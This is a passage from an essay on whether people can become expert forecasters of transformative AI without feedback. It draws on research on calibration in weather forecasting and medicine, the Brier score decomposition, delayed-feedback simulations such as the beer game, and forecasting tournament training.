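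| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they can only analyse it subjectively |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot break it into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

The table does not show how much each feature matters, and several overlap. For example, tasks that repeat usually provide feedback and make decision aids easier to develop. The table is still useful for seeing what a forecaster could change. She cannot turn the arrival of transformative AI into a repeated event, but she can break the question into parts and practise on related tasks with feedback, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend.

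People can easily be too generous when they apply such criteria to a whole profession. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on using experts to evaluate AI systems, suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Yet Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Both claims can be true if they concern different tasks, so it is better to assess each task separately.

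### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it gives people prompt and accurate feedback. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, compare the kindest environments to a video game. A player who misjudges a jump immediately sees the mistake and can try again.

Hogarth called learning environments "wicked" when their feedback is misleading. His best-known example is a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

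Researchers use the word "wicked" in different ways. Larrick and Feiler apply it to delayed, ambiguous or distorted feedback. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* reserves it for inaccurate feedback and calls an environment with delayed or inconsistent feedback "unkind". The narrower definition is helpful here because it distinguishes misleading feedback, which may teach a forecaster something false, from a lack of feedback, which may teach them nothing.

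AI forecasters face both problems, since they have no outcomes for transformative AI and the smaller outcomes they do see can mislead them. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem in retail, where managers who sell out know that demand was higher than their stock, but not by how much, and come to underestimate demand. Similarly, once a model gets nearly every question on a benchmark right, its score no longer shows how much harder a test it could have passed, so forecasters who rely on such scores may underestimate progress.

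Good feedback does not improve skill when there is no pattern to learn. Someone who bets on coin flips gets immediate, clear results but never gets better at predicting them. Larrick and Feiler therefore treat predictability as a separate limit on expertise. They point out that the same person can face both predictable and unpredictable tasks. A financial analyst, for example, can learn to value a company but can hardly learn to predict changes in its share price.

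### Watson's second route to expertise

Some political forecasters do reliably better than chance, even though these conditions seem to leave little hope for expertise where feedback is poor. Watson tries to explain how in The Brains Blog's *Expertise*. His "cognitive systems account" uses a common distinction in psychology between System 1, fast and automatic thinking, and System 2, slow and deliberate thinking. In kind environments, deliberate practice can make good performance fast and intuitive. Watson thinks people can become experts in wicked environments by training their slow, methodical reasoning instead. He calls this training "expansive practice", as quoted in *Expertise*, Almassi's review of his 2020 book on the subject.

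Watson's main example is internal medicine. Doctors need to recall a great deal quickly, but they often treat several conditions at once, and the same drug can affect two patients differently. If they rely on quick judgments, they make mistakes such as sticking to their first diagnosis. Hospitals address this through residency, supervised work in which senior doctors keep asking trainees to give explicit reasons and consider alternatives. Watson also recommends consulting people with different perspectives and learning to reason statistically, which includes starting from the base rate (how often an event happens in general) and regularly updating probabilities.

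AI forecasters could train in much the same way. A forecaster could defend each estimate to colleagues assigned to look for errors in it, and they could find some errors before the outcome is known. For example, if she gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2040, she has made a mistake, because the chance by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035. She could also adapt Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and spends two minutes writing down why. She would imagine that her date was wrong by twenty years and write down the reasons.

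Such checks can remove errors without showing that what remains is right. Watson's examples also involve more feedback than forecasters of transformative AI get. Doctors see test results and find out whether many of their patients recover, and political forecasters get scores when their questions resolve. His account may explain how people become experts when feedback is late or noisy, but he gives no example of anyone becoming an expert without feedback.

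People can also learn from outcomes others have seen, as medical students do when they study the results of past treatments. But this only works if somebody has tested the ideas properly. Larrick and Feiler point out that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries even though it harmed their patients.

The second route therefore still requires resolved forecasts, to show that the methods work on some questions, and supervisors who challenge the reasoning. It also requires evidence that the methods carry over to much less well-defined questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) raises doubts about whether they do, because many real problems lack the clear deadlines and fixed set of possible answers that tournament questions have.

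## Weather forecasters and learning from fast, verified outcomes

Weather forecasters are probably the best-documented example of professionals who estimate probabilities well. They answer much the same questions every day and soon see the results, so they get the regular feedback that forecasters of transformative AI lack. They also have physical models and long records of past weather, which makes it hard to tell how much of their skill comes from feedback.

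### How accurate the rain forecasts are

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 weather predictions, each weighted by how sure he was. Those he marked as almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. He could evidently tell his stronger forecasts from his weaker ones, but his weights were not yet probabilities, so no one could check their calibration.

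Early attempts to forecast with probabilities had mixed results. In 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave a probability of rain with each of 1,095 twelve-hour forecasts, and most of their probabilities were too high. They may have been hedging, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. In another set of 4,138 forecasts, reported in 1962, the forecasters were overconfident in both directions. It rained less often than they expected when they thought rain was likely, and more often than they expected when they thought it was unlikely.

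The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, added the chance of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. From April 1967 to March 1968 it collected results from across the country. One quarter of these data contained more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three periods ahead. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points for the nearest period and 5 for the furthest. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this success partly to the forecasters' years of practice with probabilities. He also noted that these were real forecasts for the public, while some earlier results came from experiments. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for temperature as well as rain.

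How well calibrated temperature forecasts are may depend on how the question is asked. In *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) studied four experienced forecasters in Denver. Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the next high or low. Their 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and their 75% ranges 73% of the time. The other two assigned probabilities to ranges of fixed width and were overconfident. They gave the 5-degree ranges an average probability of 60% and the 9-degree ranges 80%, but these contained the temperature only 46% and 66% of the time. With two people in each group, the difference could also be due to the individual forecasters.

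In St Louis, the same researchers studied fourteen forecasters who gave the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges and anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at one gauge is also rain in the area, so the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance for any gauge. On 59 of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the area a lower chance than at least one gauge. On another 685, they gave the area exactly the same chance as the gauge with the highest chance, which makes sense only if rain anywhere in the area always includes rain at that gauge. The forecasters had plenty of practice at forecasting rain for a single point, but it had not prepared them for a closely related question.

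### Splitting the Brier score

Since a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be no use to anyone, it helps to separate calibration from the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. In 1973, Murphy published a way to split the Brier score that does this. The first step is to group together all the days on which the forecaster stated the same probability. Then

Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

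With N days in total, of which a share c were wet, the three parts are:

- Base uncertainty is c(1 − c). It depends on the climate, so the forecaster cannot change it.
- Calibration error is (1/N) × Σ n(p − o)². The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of days in a group, p the probability stated for them, and o the share of them that were wet.
- Discrimination is (1/N) × Σ n(o − c)². It is high if some groups of days turn out much wetter than average and others much drier. Meteorologists call it "resolution".

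Suppose that it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster says 80% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. The base uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but it rained on only 60% of the days when she said 80%, so her calibration error is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016. Her discrimination is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. Her Brier score is therefore

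0.21 + 0.016 − 0.06 = 0.166

She could remove the calibration error without learning anything new about the weather, by saying 60% whenever she feels like saying 80%. This would improve her score to 0.150. A list of past results is enough for her to make that correction, but it may not be enough to improve her discrimination, which would require finding better signs of which days will be wet.

### What the feedback contributed

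The most direct field test of feedback took place at Zierikzee in the Netherlands, where forecasters gave probabilities for wind speed, visibility and rain over two years. After the first year, they saw an evaluation of their results. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared the two years and found that the feedback on calibration had helped. But the forecasters also had another year's experience by the second year, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of experience.

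Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared types of feedback in the laboratory. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Before each of the last three sessions, they received either the outcomes or one of three analyses of their performance. The calibration analysis made people better calibrated and less likely to give probabilities that were too high. This fits the Zierikzee result, where forecasters also saw an evaluation of many forecasts together.

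People do not always learn from the outcomes they see. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week. The dealers were no better calibrated than other people when judging how often certain hands come up. The researchers suggested that dealers have no reason to pay attention, because their job does not depend on predicting the cards. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have users who rely on them and complain when they are wrong.

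What people learn from feedback may also depend on what they already know. Students in one introductory course improved only over their first few forecasts, then levelled off at about the accuracy of "persistence", or assuming that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Advanced meteorology students in earlier studies had improved more. Their education probably helped them understand why a forecast had failed, although they may also have already been more interested in weather.

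Classroom knowledge only partly predicts forecasting skill. Among students who forecast the weather in Seattle, the correlation between forecasting scores and exam results was about 0.4, so exam results accounted for about 16% of the variance in forecasting scores. Practice improved forecasts of clouds, wind and temperature, where local knowledge is useful. It made little difference to rain forecasts, probably because the computer models were already good and students could add little to them.

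A national forecasting contest for American students provides a larger record. Among 1,922 people who took part in more than one semester, scores differed significantly between the first and last semesters, and preliminary results suggest that scores rise with experience. People who entered voluntarily also did better than those who had to enter for a course. The most motivated students are the most likely to continue, so practice probably explains only part of the difference between beginners and veterans.

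Forecasters can spend years gaining experience that does little for their judgment. Meteorologists distinguish experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in working out what the atmosphere is doing. In a 1996 study of education and experience among student and veteran forecasters, Roebber and Bosart pointed out that the mechanical procedures keep changing. A forecaster who spends her time learning new software and otherwise copies the computer guidance will not learn much about weather. AI researchers could easily have the same problem, since they need to keep learning new tools.

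### Doctors judging pneumonia

Doctors also make probability judgments every day, but they often don't find out whether they were right. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance that patients had pneumonia. Two secondhand accounts, probably of the same study, give slightly different figures. According to Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, 20% of patients had pneumonia when doctors were on average 88% confident that they did. A book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* reports that about 15% had it when doctors said 90%. The book also reports that when weather forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time.

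Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors still responded sensibly to how much the presence or absence of each symptom mattered, and appeared to use base rates correctly. In terms of the split Brier score, they had some discrimination but a very large calibration error. In principle, a table that converted "90%" into "15%" or "20%" would have removed much of this error, but someone would have had to collect the results to make it.

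The error seems to have arisen partly because the doctors' own decisions determined which results they saw. In data from an outpatient clinic, doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order one for every patient who had it. They therefore learned mostly from patients they already suspected of having pneumonia, and favoured the signs that went with the disease among those patients, although other signs predicted it better across all the cases. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check rain gauge readings whether or not they forecast rain.

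Doctors also have a reason to err on the high side, since missing a case of pneumonia can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. This may explain some of the overestimates in the clinic. It is a less convincing explanation for the results of a more recent survey, which asked practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states about imaginary patients. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports that senior physicians gave a 95% chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray, while the scientific evidence supported 46% to 65%. After a negative X-ray they said 50%, while the correct figure was 10% to 19%. Their estimates were closer to the evidence than those of doctors still in training, so experience may have helped a bit.

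Doctors can improve when conditions are better. In a study of diagnostic skill that used receiver operating characteristic analysis, a way of measuring discrimination, 56 paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Those with more training predicted the X-ray results with better calibration and discrimination, but showed no regular improvement on the throat cultures. Doctors can look up the results of both tests, so access to feedback alone doesn't explain the difference. The visible signs may be a poor guide to what a throat culture will show, in which case the task doesn't meet the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a valid environment.

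In CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, the researcher Ashley Meyer compares doctors unfavourably with weather forecasters because doctors do not usually get feedback on their diagnoses. The lack of feedback probably explains much of the gap, but the two professions differ in several other ways.

### What else weather forecasters have

Forecasters and the public can agree on whether it rained only because precipitation has a fixed definition. In the United States, it officially means at least 0.01 inches at a point, usually the official rain gauge. When researchers scored more than 6,000 forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count smaller traces of rain. If traces counted, the six-hour forecasts looked well calibrated and the twelve-hour probabilities looked too low. If traces did not count, the six-hour probabilities looked too high and the twelve-hour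 forecasts looked well calibrated. A vague definition of transformative AI could likewise make a forecaster's score almost meaningless.

The atmosphere obeys the same physical laws from one year to the next, so forecasters can build models of it and use decades of records to work out how often rain follows a given pattern. A new forecaster starts with a good estimate and has to learn only when to change it. Wright and colleagues list the output of statistical techniques among the reasons for forecasters' success, along with detailed feedback, varied weather and practice in expressing uncertainty as numbers.

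Forecasts do not change the weather either. Wright and colleagues contrast this with a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly, then takes their bad tips as proof that he is a good judge of people. AI forecasts could also influence the outcomes they predict, on a larger scale. If investors believe a forecast of rapid progress and pay for more computing power, they may help to make it come true. A forecast of catastrophe could lead governments to prevent one, which would make even a sound warning look wrong.

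Even with daily feedback, a forecaster may see some of the most dangerous storms only once in ten years. The National Weather Service therefore trains forecasters on archived storms with its Weather Event Simulator. The software replays the radar and other data at their original pace, and the trainee has to decide when to issue warnings before seeing what happens next. Afterwards she can compare her warnings with what the storm did.

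A weather simulator needs to include ordinary days as well as disasters. If every exercise ends in a tornado, trainees will learn to issue too many warnings. AI forecasters could practice in a similar way by predicting how past technologies developed, but they have far fewer cases to choose from, and it is hard to find people who don't already know how those technologies turned out.

### What people add to the computer models

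A forecaster who has learned from feedback still has to improve on the models. Murphy and Winkler tested this in the early 1970s with fifteen forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle, who estimated the chance of rain before and after they saw the computer's probabilities. The forecasters scored slightly better than the computer in Seattle and slightly worse in Great Falls. Seeing the computer's forecast seemed to help slightly in Great Falls and hurt slightly in Seattle. Wright and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which, for certain kinds of weather, National Weather Service forecasters beat the statistical techniques then available.

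Computer forecasts have since improved a great deal. For two decades, forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center made better rain forecasts than the raw output of the main American weather models. But by the early 2010s they could not beat the best model guidance once statisticians had corrected it for known biases. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular operation and reported that it did better than the centre's physical model on many measures. The fast, plentiful results that made human forecasters good also make it possible to train AI models like this one, which learned from decades of recorded weather, far more than any person could see in a career.

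Human forecasters may still help when a model goes wrong in a way they recognise, or when someone has to decide whether to evacuate a town. But in routine forecasts, they had lost most of their accuracy advantage over the best automated guidance even before AI models came into use.

### Which ingredients AI forecasting has

The table compares weather forecasting with AI questions that resolve within a year and with the arrival of transformative AI.

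| Ingredient | Weather | One-year AI questions | Arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Daily | One or a few rounds a year | Happens at most once |
| Agreed verification | Rain gauges and thermometers | Possible, if the rules are fixed in advance | People dispute the definition |
| A model to start from | Tested physical models | Trends in benchmarks and computing power | Several models, none tested on an actual arrival |
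| Base rates | Decades of records | A few years of records | A few loosely comparable events |
| Stable relationships | Laws of physics | New methods can break a trend | Unknown |
| Outcome unaffected by the forecast | Yes | Mostly | Not necessarily |

Forecasters of one-year AI questions can build some of this themselves, for example by agreeing how to settle a question before anyone answers it. The Zierikzee study suggests that someone should also tally the results and show each forecaster her calibration, since patterns are hard to see one surprise at a time.

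But building up a useful record would be slow. The forecaster who says 80% when the true frequency is 60% is off by 20 percentage points. Over 40 independent forecasts, chance would typically move the observed frequency by about 8 points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 40 is 0.077), so her error would stand out fairly clearly. In the rain example, she made 40 such forecasts in 100 days, so she could find the error in a little over three months, or somewhat longer if wet days come in runs. If 100 AI questions a year are worth about 3.3 independent forecasts, as calculated earlier, she would need about 12 years, even if she said 80% to every question.

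A weather forecaster who finds that events she gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time can correct for it next month, because the atmosphere will still behave in the same way. By the time an AI forecaster can check her predictions, the methods for building AI may have changed so much that her old errors are little help in correcting her new forecasts.

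## Experiments on learning when feedback is delayed

To study how people learn when feedback is delayed, researchers have put them in charge of a simulated supply chain, fire brigade or company, where the experimenter can set the delays and repeat the task. People usually do much worse than a simple decision rule would. Practice sometimes helps, but they often learn less from it than their improving scores suggest.

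### The beer game

MIT developed the beer distribution game to teach management students. Four players run a supply chain in which a retailer orders beer from a wholesaler, the wholesaler orders from a distributor, and the distributor orders from a factory. Beer takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case they owe a customer. The players try to keep the team's total cost low, but they are not supposed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

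The public buys four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 onwards. Although demand changes only once, most teams go from severe shortages to huge surpluses. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had would have cost $204, and the lowest possible cost may be less than that. Orders swung more widely at each step up the chain, with the average peak rising from 15 cases a week at the retailer to 32 at the factory.

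The main cause was that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter walks past. Suppose a player is 10 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. She orders 10 cases, and because she is still 10 short in each of the next three weeks, she orders 10 more each time. By the time the first delivery arrives, she has ordered 40 cases, 30 more than she needed.

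In rough form, her extra order each week is

extra order = shortage − β × extra cases already on the way

Here β is the share of the earlier orders that the player takes into account. The diner has a β of 0. With a β of 1, the player would order 10 cases once and then wait. Sterman estimated an average β of 0.34 from the players' decisions. With that value, she would order 10 cases, then 6.6, 4.4 and 2.9, or about 24 in all. Most players' orders were less extreme because they tried to close only part of the gap each week. But their suppliers kept running out too, so deliveries took longer and more orders piled up.

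After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, peaking anywhere from 12 to 40 cases a week. They blamed the customers for their losses, and some did not believe him when he showed them the real figures. Many thought better forecasts of demand would have helped, but a player who ignores the orders she has already placed will order too much even with a perfect forecast. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, found that the swings persisted even when every player knew how likely each level of demand was.

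Sterman's results come from single plays of the beer game, so they can't show whether practice helps. He suspected that it would help only slowly, because many players finish a game wrongly blaming the customers and so see no reason to change how they order. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, later had people play repeatedly and found that they improved significantly.

### Fighting simulated forest fires

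The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delays with a computer game in which the player, as fire chief, watches a map of a forest and sends out firefighting units as fires appear. Brehmer and Elg, in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three kinds of delay. "Dead time" is the time between an order and the start of any response. The "time constant" is how long the action itself takes, including a unit's drive to the fire. An "information delay" is the time between a result and the report of it.

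In Brehmer's early experiments, people soon learned to cope with the driving time by sending many units quickly, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest in *Achieving what cannot be done* that this is because players can watch a unit drive across the map but have to infer the other delays. A chief who gets late reports may read that a fire is still burning after her units have put it out.

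Brehmer and Nählinder then checked whether players were judging the driving time well or just sending every unit they had. Ten students fought 28 fires each. They sent about the right number of units to distant fires (an average of 4.2 when four were needed) but too many to nearby ones (3.2 when one was needed). They lost less forest after the first seven fires and then stopped improving. Many of their orders moved units around the map before a fire started. In a second experiment, players who had to keep their units still until the fire began did not distinguish between small and large fires.

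Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students much better conditions for learning. The students practised on 60 fires, each of which needed either one unit or two. The computer told them within seconds whether they had made the best choice, and after a mistake they had to watch the correct solution. Their choices did not change significantly over the 60 fires, and they tended to send two units to be safe. Feedback came too quickly for delay to be the problem. The students seem to have had trouble working out how far a fire would spread while the units were on their way, and seeing the right answer afterwards did not teach them how.

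### Five rounds in a simulated market

Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, used a more realistic task and gave people longer to learn. In their experiment, 122 people at MIT, mostly business students, ran a simulated company launching a new product. Participants set the product's price and the company's production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. New capacity took about a year to build. Sales grew quickly through word of mouth, then fell once most potential customers had bought the product.

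One student's notes show how hard it was to keep up. He first guessed that the market would reach 300,000 units. As orders kept growing, he raised his capacity target to 500,000 and vowed never to add more, then made the same vow at 1 million and again at 1.5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million a quarter, but his target eventually reached 5 million. By quarter 21 he had lost $475 million and wrote that the company should fire its chief executive.

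The students played five rounds and saw full results after every decision. Paich and Sterman compared them with a naive rule that extended recent growth and made no allowance for the market filling up. The students beat this rule in fewer than 4% of first rounds and 17% of fifth rounds. By the end, their profits had leveled off at about 60% of the rule's.

Participants improved mostly by remembering how large the market had been. In later rounds they paid less attention to current orders and built towards the level they remembered, which worked because the potential market was the same size every time. They did not get better at handling the conditions that made the boom and bust more severe, such as strong word of mouth. With the strongest word of mouth and the fewest repeat purchases, they lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million.

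People who practise forecasting AI benchmark scores could improve in the same shallow way. If scores on several benchmarks have risen at similar rates, a forecaster can do well by remembering the usual rate, without learning anything about what drives progress. She would then be no better prepared for a year in which the rate changed.

### Misjudging the length of a delay

Delays can also lead people to credit the wrong cause. A factory manager who moves workers from maintenance to production sees output rise that week, but the resulting breakdowns come months later. He may conclude that pressing people to work harder raises output, and then blame the breakdowns on lazy workers.

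Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, studied this problem with simulated learners. An earlier version of the work, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describes the set-up in detail. A learner divides 100 units of resources among three activities, and the result is

output = A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6)

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the amounts given to each activity. The best split is 50, 33 and 17. This is an easy problem, because there is only one best answer and small steps towards it always raise output. The researchers tried four ways of learning. The simplest did more of whatever had seemed to work, and the most sophisticated started with the correct formula and had to estimate only its exponents.

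Without delays, all four methods reached at least 93% of the best output on average within 240 periods. The researchers then delayed the effect of the first activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated learner still believed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four methods eventually did worse than choosing a split at random and keeping it. Learners often settled on a poor split and stopped experimenting, as if they had found the best one. But when a learner knew the true length of the delay, all four methods found the best split.

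Even a learner who knows how long the delay is has more to keep track of when it is long. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, another simulation study, found that the complexity of the learning problem grows exponentially with the length of the delay. For example, if someone chooses among three options each month and the result depends on the last four months' choices, there are 81 possible histories to tell apart. If it depends on the last eight, there are 6,561.

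Experiments with people have found similar but less dramatic results. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes 249 online participants who each ran a simulated service firm for four rounds of 24 quarters. They could keep labour costs low, which paid off quickly, or invest in skilled staff, which cost more at first but was eventually 50% more profitable. Longer delays pushed people towards the low-cost strategy, even after four rounds. The effect was statistically clear but small compared with other differences between people. Delays, random noise and personal background together explained only 7% of the variation in performance.

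Rahmandad and Gary (2020) report in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* that experienced managers, too, were drawn to quick returns. The managers trusted their existing beliefs more than ordinary participants did, so they did worse when the simulated firm did not work as they expected. A forecaster with long experience in AI could have the same disadvantage if progress starts to depend on something new.

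The effect of delays by themselves is less clear. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) separately varied the length of a delay and how strongly people's decisions changed the situation they were responding to. People performed worse when this feedback was stronger, but Diehl could not show that the length of the delay had any effect. Rahmandad and colleagues cite a later experiment, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995), as evidence that delays make decisions worse and that people find it hard to learn in systems with delays.

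### Underestimating exponential growth

The student who kept vowing to build no more capacity also underestimated exponential growth, as people tend to do. In exponential growth, a quantity is multiplied by the same factor at every step. Someone who continues the series 1, 2, 4, 8 by adding 4 each time will expect 28 after five more steps, but continued doubling gives 256.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below 10% of the correct value, and they did worse when the growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved their answers. Timmers and Wagenaar later found that people made smaller errors when they saw the same change as a shrinking quantity, such as land per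 person instead of people per square mile.

Paich and Sterman predicted from this research that their students would do worse when word of mouth made demand grow faster, and the students did. Practice helped a little. On average, the students made no allowance for growth in the first round. By the fifth, they raised their capacity targets by about 1% to allow for further growth if demand had grown by 10% in the last quarter. Under the naive rule, they would have raised them by 32%, because the new capacity would take a year to arrive.

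AI forecasters can avoid much of this error by calculating instead of guessing. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so someone forecasting METR's time horizon can extend the line, but she still has to judge how long the growth will last. People in the simulated markets did worse if they were slow to expand, but also if they were still expanding when the boom ended.

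### What helped

Sterman replaced each player with a formula fitted to that player's own decisions, and costs fell by about 5%, because the formula's orders did not change erratically from week to week. The same kind of formula with better settings cut costs to a tenth. But he found those settings by simulating the game many times, which nobody can do for the arrival of transformative AI.

Teaching people how a system works may help too. In *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, Bois found that players of the computer game STRATEGEM-2 made better decisions when they had a decision rule and better instruction about the system. Earlier attempts to help people with such tasks had mixed results. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies from 1978 to 1997, found that task complexity generally affected performance, while the evidence on decision aids remained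 in dispute.

Noticing that a system is complicated does not seem to be enough to manage it well. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting results to participants. Their explanations of their decisions showed that they were aware of the complications, but they could not deal with them effectively under either format.

Another remedy is to speed up time in a simulation. Players of the beer game get through about 36 weeks in 90 minutes, and Paich and Sterman's students had ten days to complete fifty years of business. This lets people practice repeatedly, and their average results improve. In a scuba-diving simulator, practice even narrowed the gap between people who faced delays and people who did not. But Paich and Sterman's students learned little about why markets boom and collapse, so fast simulations probably work best together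 with instruction on how the system works.

Brehmer and Nählinder's players chose to position their units across the map before a fire started, which reduced their need to predict how each fire would spread. Many American cities similarly place fire stations so that an engine can reach any building within a set number of minutes. Governments could likewise prepare for a range of dates for transformative AI, which would make them less dependent on accurate forecasts.

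### Controlling a system and watching one

These results do not apply directly to AI forecasters, because the participants were controlling a system and forecasters mostly just watch one. A beer-game player who orders too much has to pay for the beer when it arrives, whereas a forecaster who revises her date too far can just change it back the next day. Governments and funders are more like the players. If a funder starts a research programme and sees no results for two years, it may start several more before learning whether the first one worked.

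Forecasters might still make a version of the players' mistake by reacting several times to the same cause. Suppose a company announces a huge data centre, opens it, trains a model there and then reports record scores. A forecaster who adds 5 percentage points to her probability of transformative AI by 2040 at each step will have added 20 points in all. Some of the later news is informative, since the project could have failed, but the announcement already implied much of it. If she then notices her number is too high, she may cut it sharply. The experiments suggest that forecasters might overcorrect in this way, but none of them tested people who forecast AI.

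The experiments also suggest that a forecaster might make the opposite mistake, treating every surprise as a one-off and hardly changing her estimate. Rahmandad and Gary's managers held on to their beliefs for too long, and Paich and Sterman's students relied more and more on what they remembered from earlier rounds.

She can check for both mistakes before transformative AI arrives. If her probability for 2040 always reflects everything she knows, she should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If her increases are usually followed by decreases, she is probably overreacting to news, and if they are usually followed by further increases, she is probably reacting too slowly. She would need a long series of revisions to tell, because a few years of unexpectedly fast progress would produce several increases in a row even if she had judged each one well. She also can't use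 this test to judge whether her probability is roughly accurate, since someone who started with a bad estimate and never changed it would show no pattern.

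## Trials of training and practice in general forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test judgment more directly than simulated companies do, because participants give probabilities for real events and later see their scores. In the largest trials, less than an hour of training made forecasts 6 to 12% more accurate. The effect of practice is much less clear. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, a far shorter period than a forecast about the 2040s has to cover.

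### Older calibration training

Psychologists were training people to give better probabilities decades before these tournaments. In an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980, people gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. Participants also improved modestly on several related tasks, but not at all on two others.

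Calibration is often easier to improve than discrimination, which usually takes knowledge of the subject. In Stone and Opel's 2000 study of students judging works of art, feedback on the students' accuracy improved their calibration but not their discrimination, and teaching them about art did the reverse. Someone forecasting AI could likewise learn within a few rounds of feedback that she is overconfident, and still be no better at predicting which benchmarks models will solve next.

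*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviews several weaknesses of these older experiments. Most participants were students with little reason to care about the task. The training often lasted 10 to 15 minutes and dealt with a single bias, and many studies tested people only once, which left it unclear whether the gains lasted. Simply telling people about biases seemed to help least. Students reasoned better after university courses in statistics, but they had chosen those courses and may have differed from other students to begin with.

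### The Good Judgment Project's training

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, sponsored forecasting tournaments on world politics and economics. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomised experiments on its volunteers. In the first two years, all of these volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree.

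*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes those first two years. In year 1, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which differed in training and in whether people worked alone, saw others' forecasts or joined a team. The training took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine a wider range of futures and to keep their probabilities consistent.

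Chang and colleagues followed the experiment for all four years. The table gives the average Brier scores of people who worked alone and tried more than 30 questions in a year. The project used an older version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions its scores are double those from the formula given earlier. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained in probability | Improvement |
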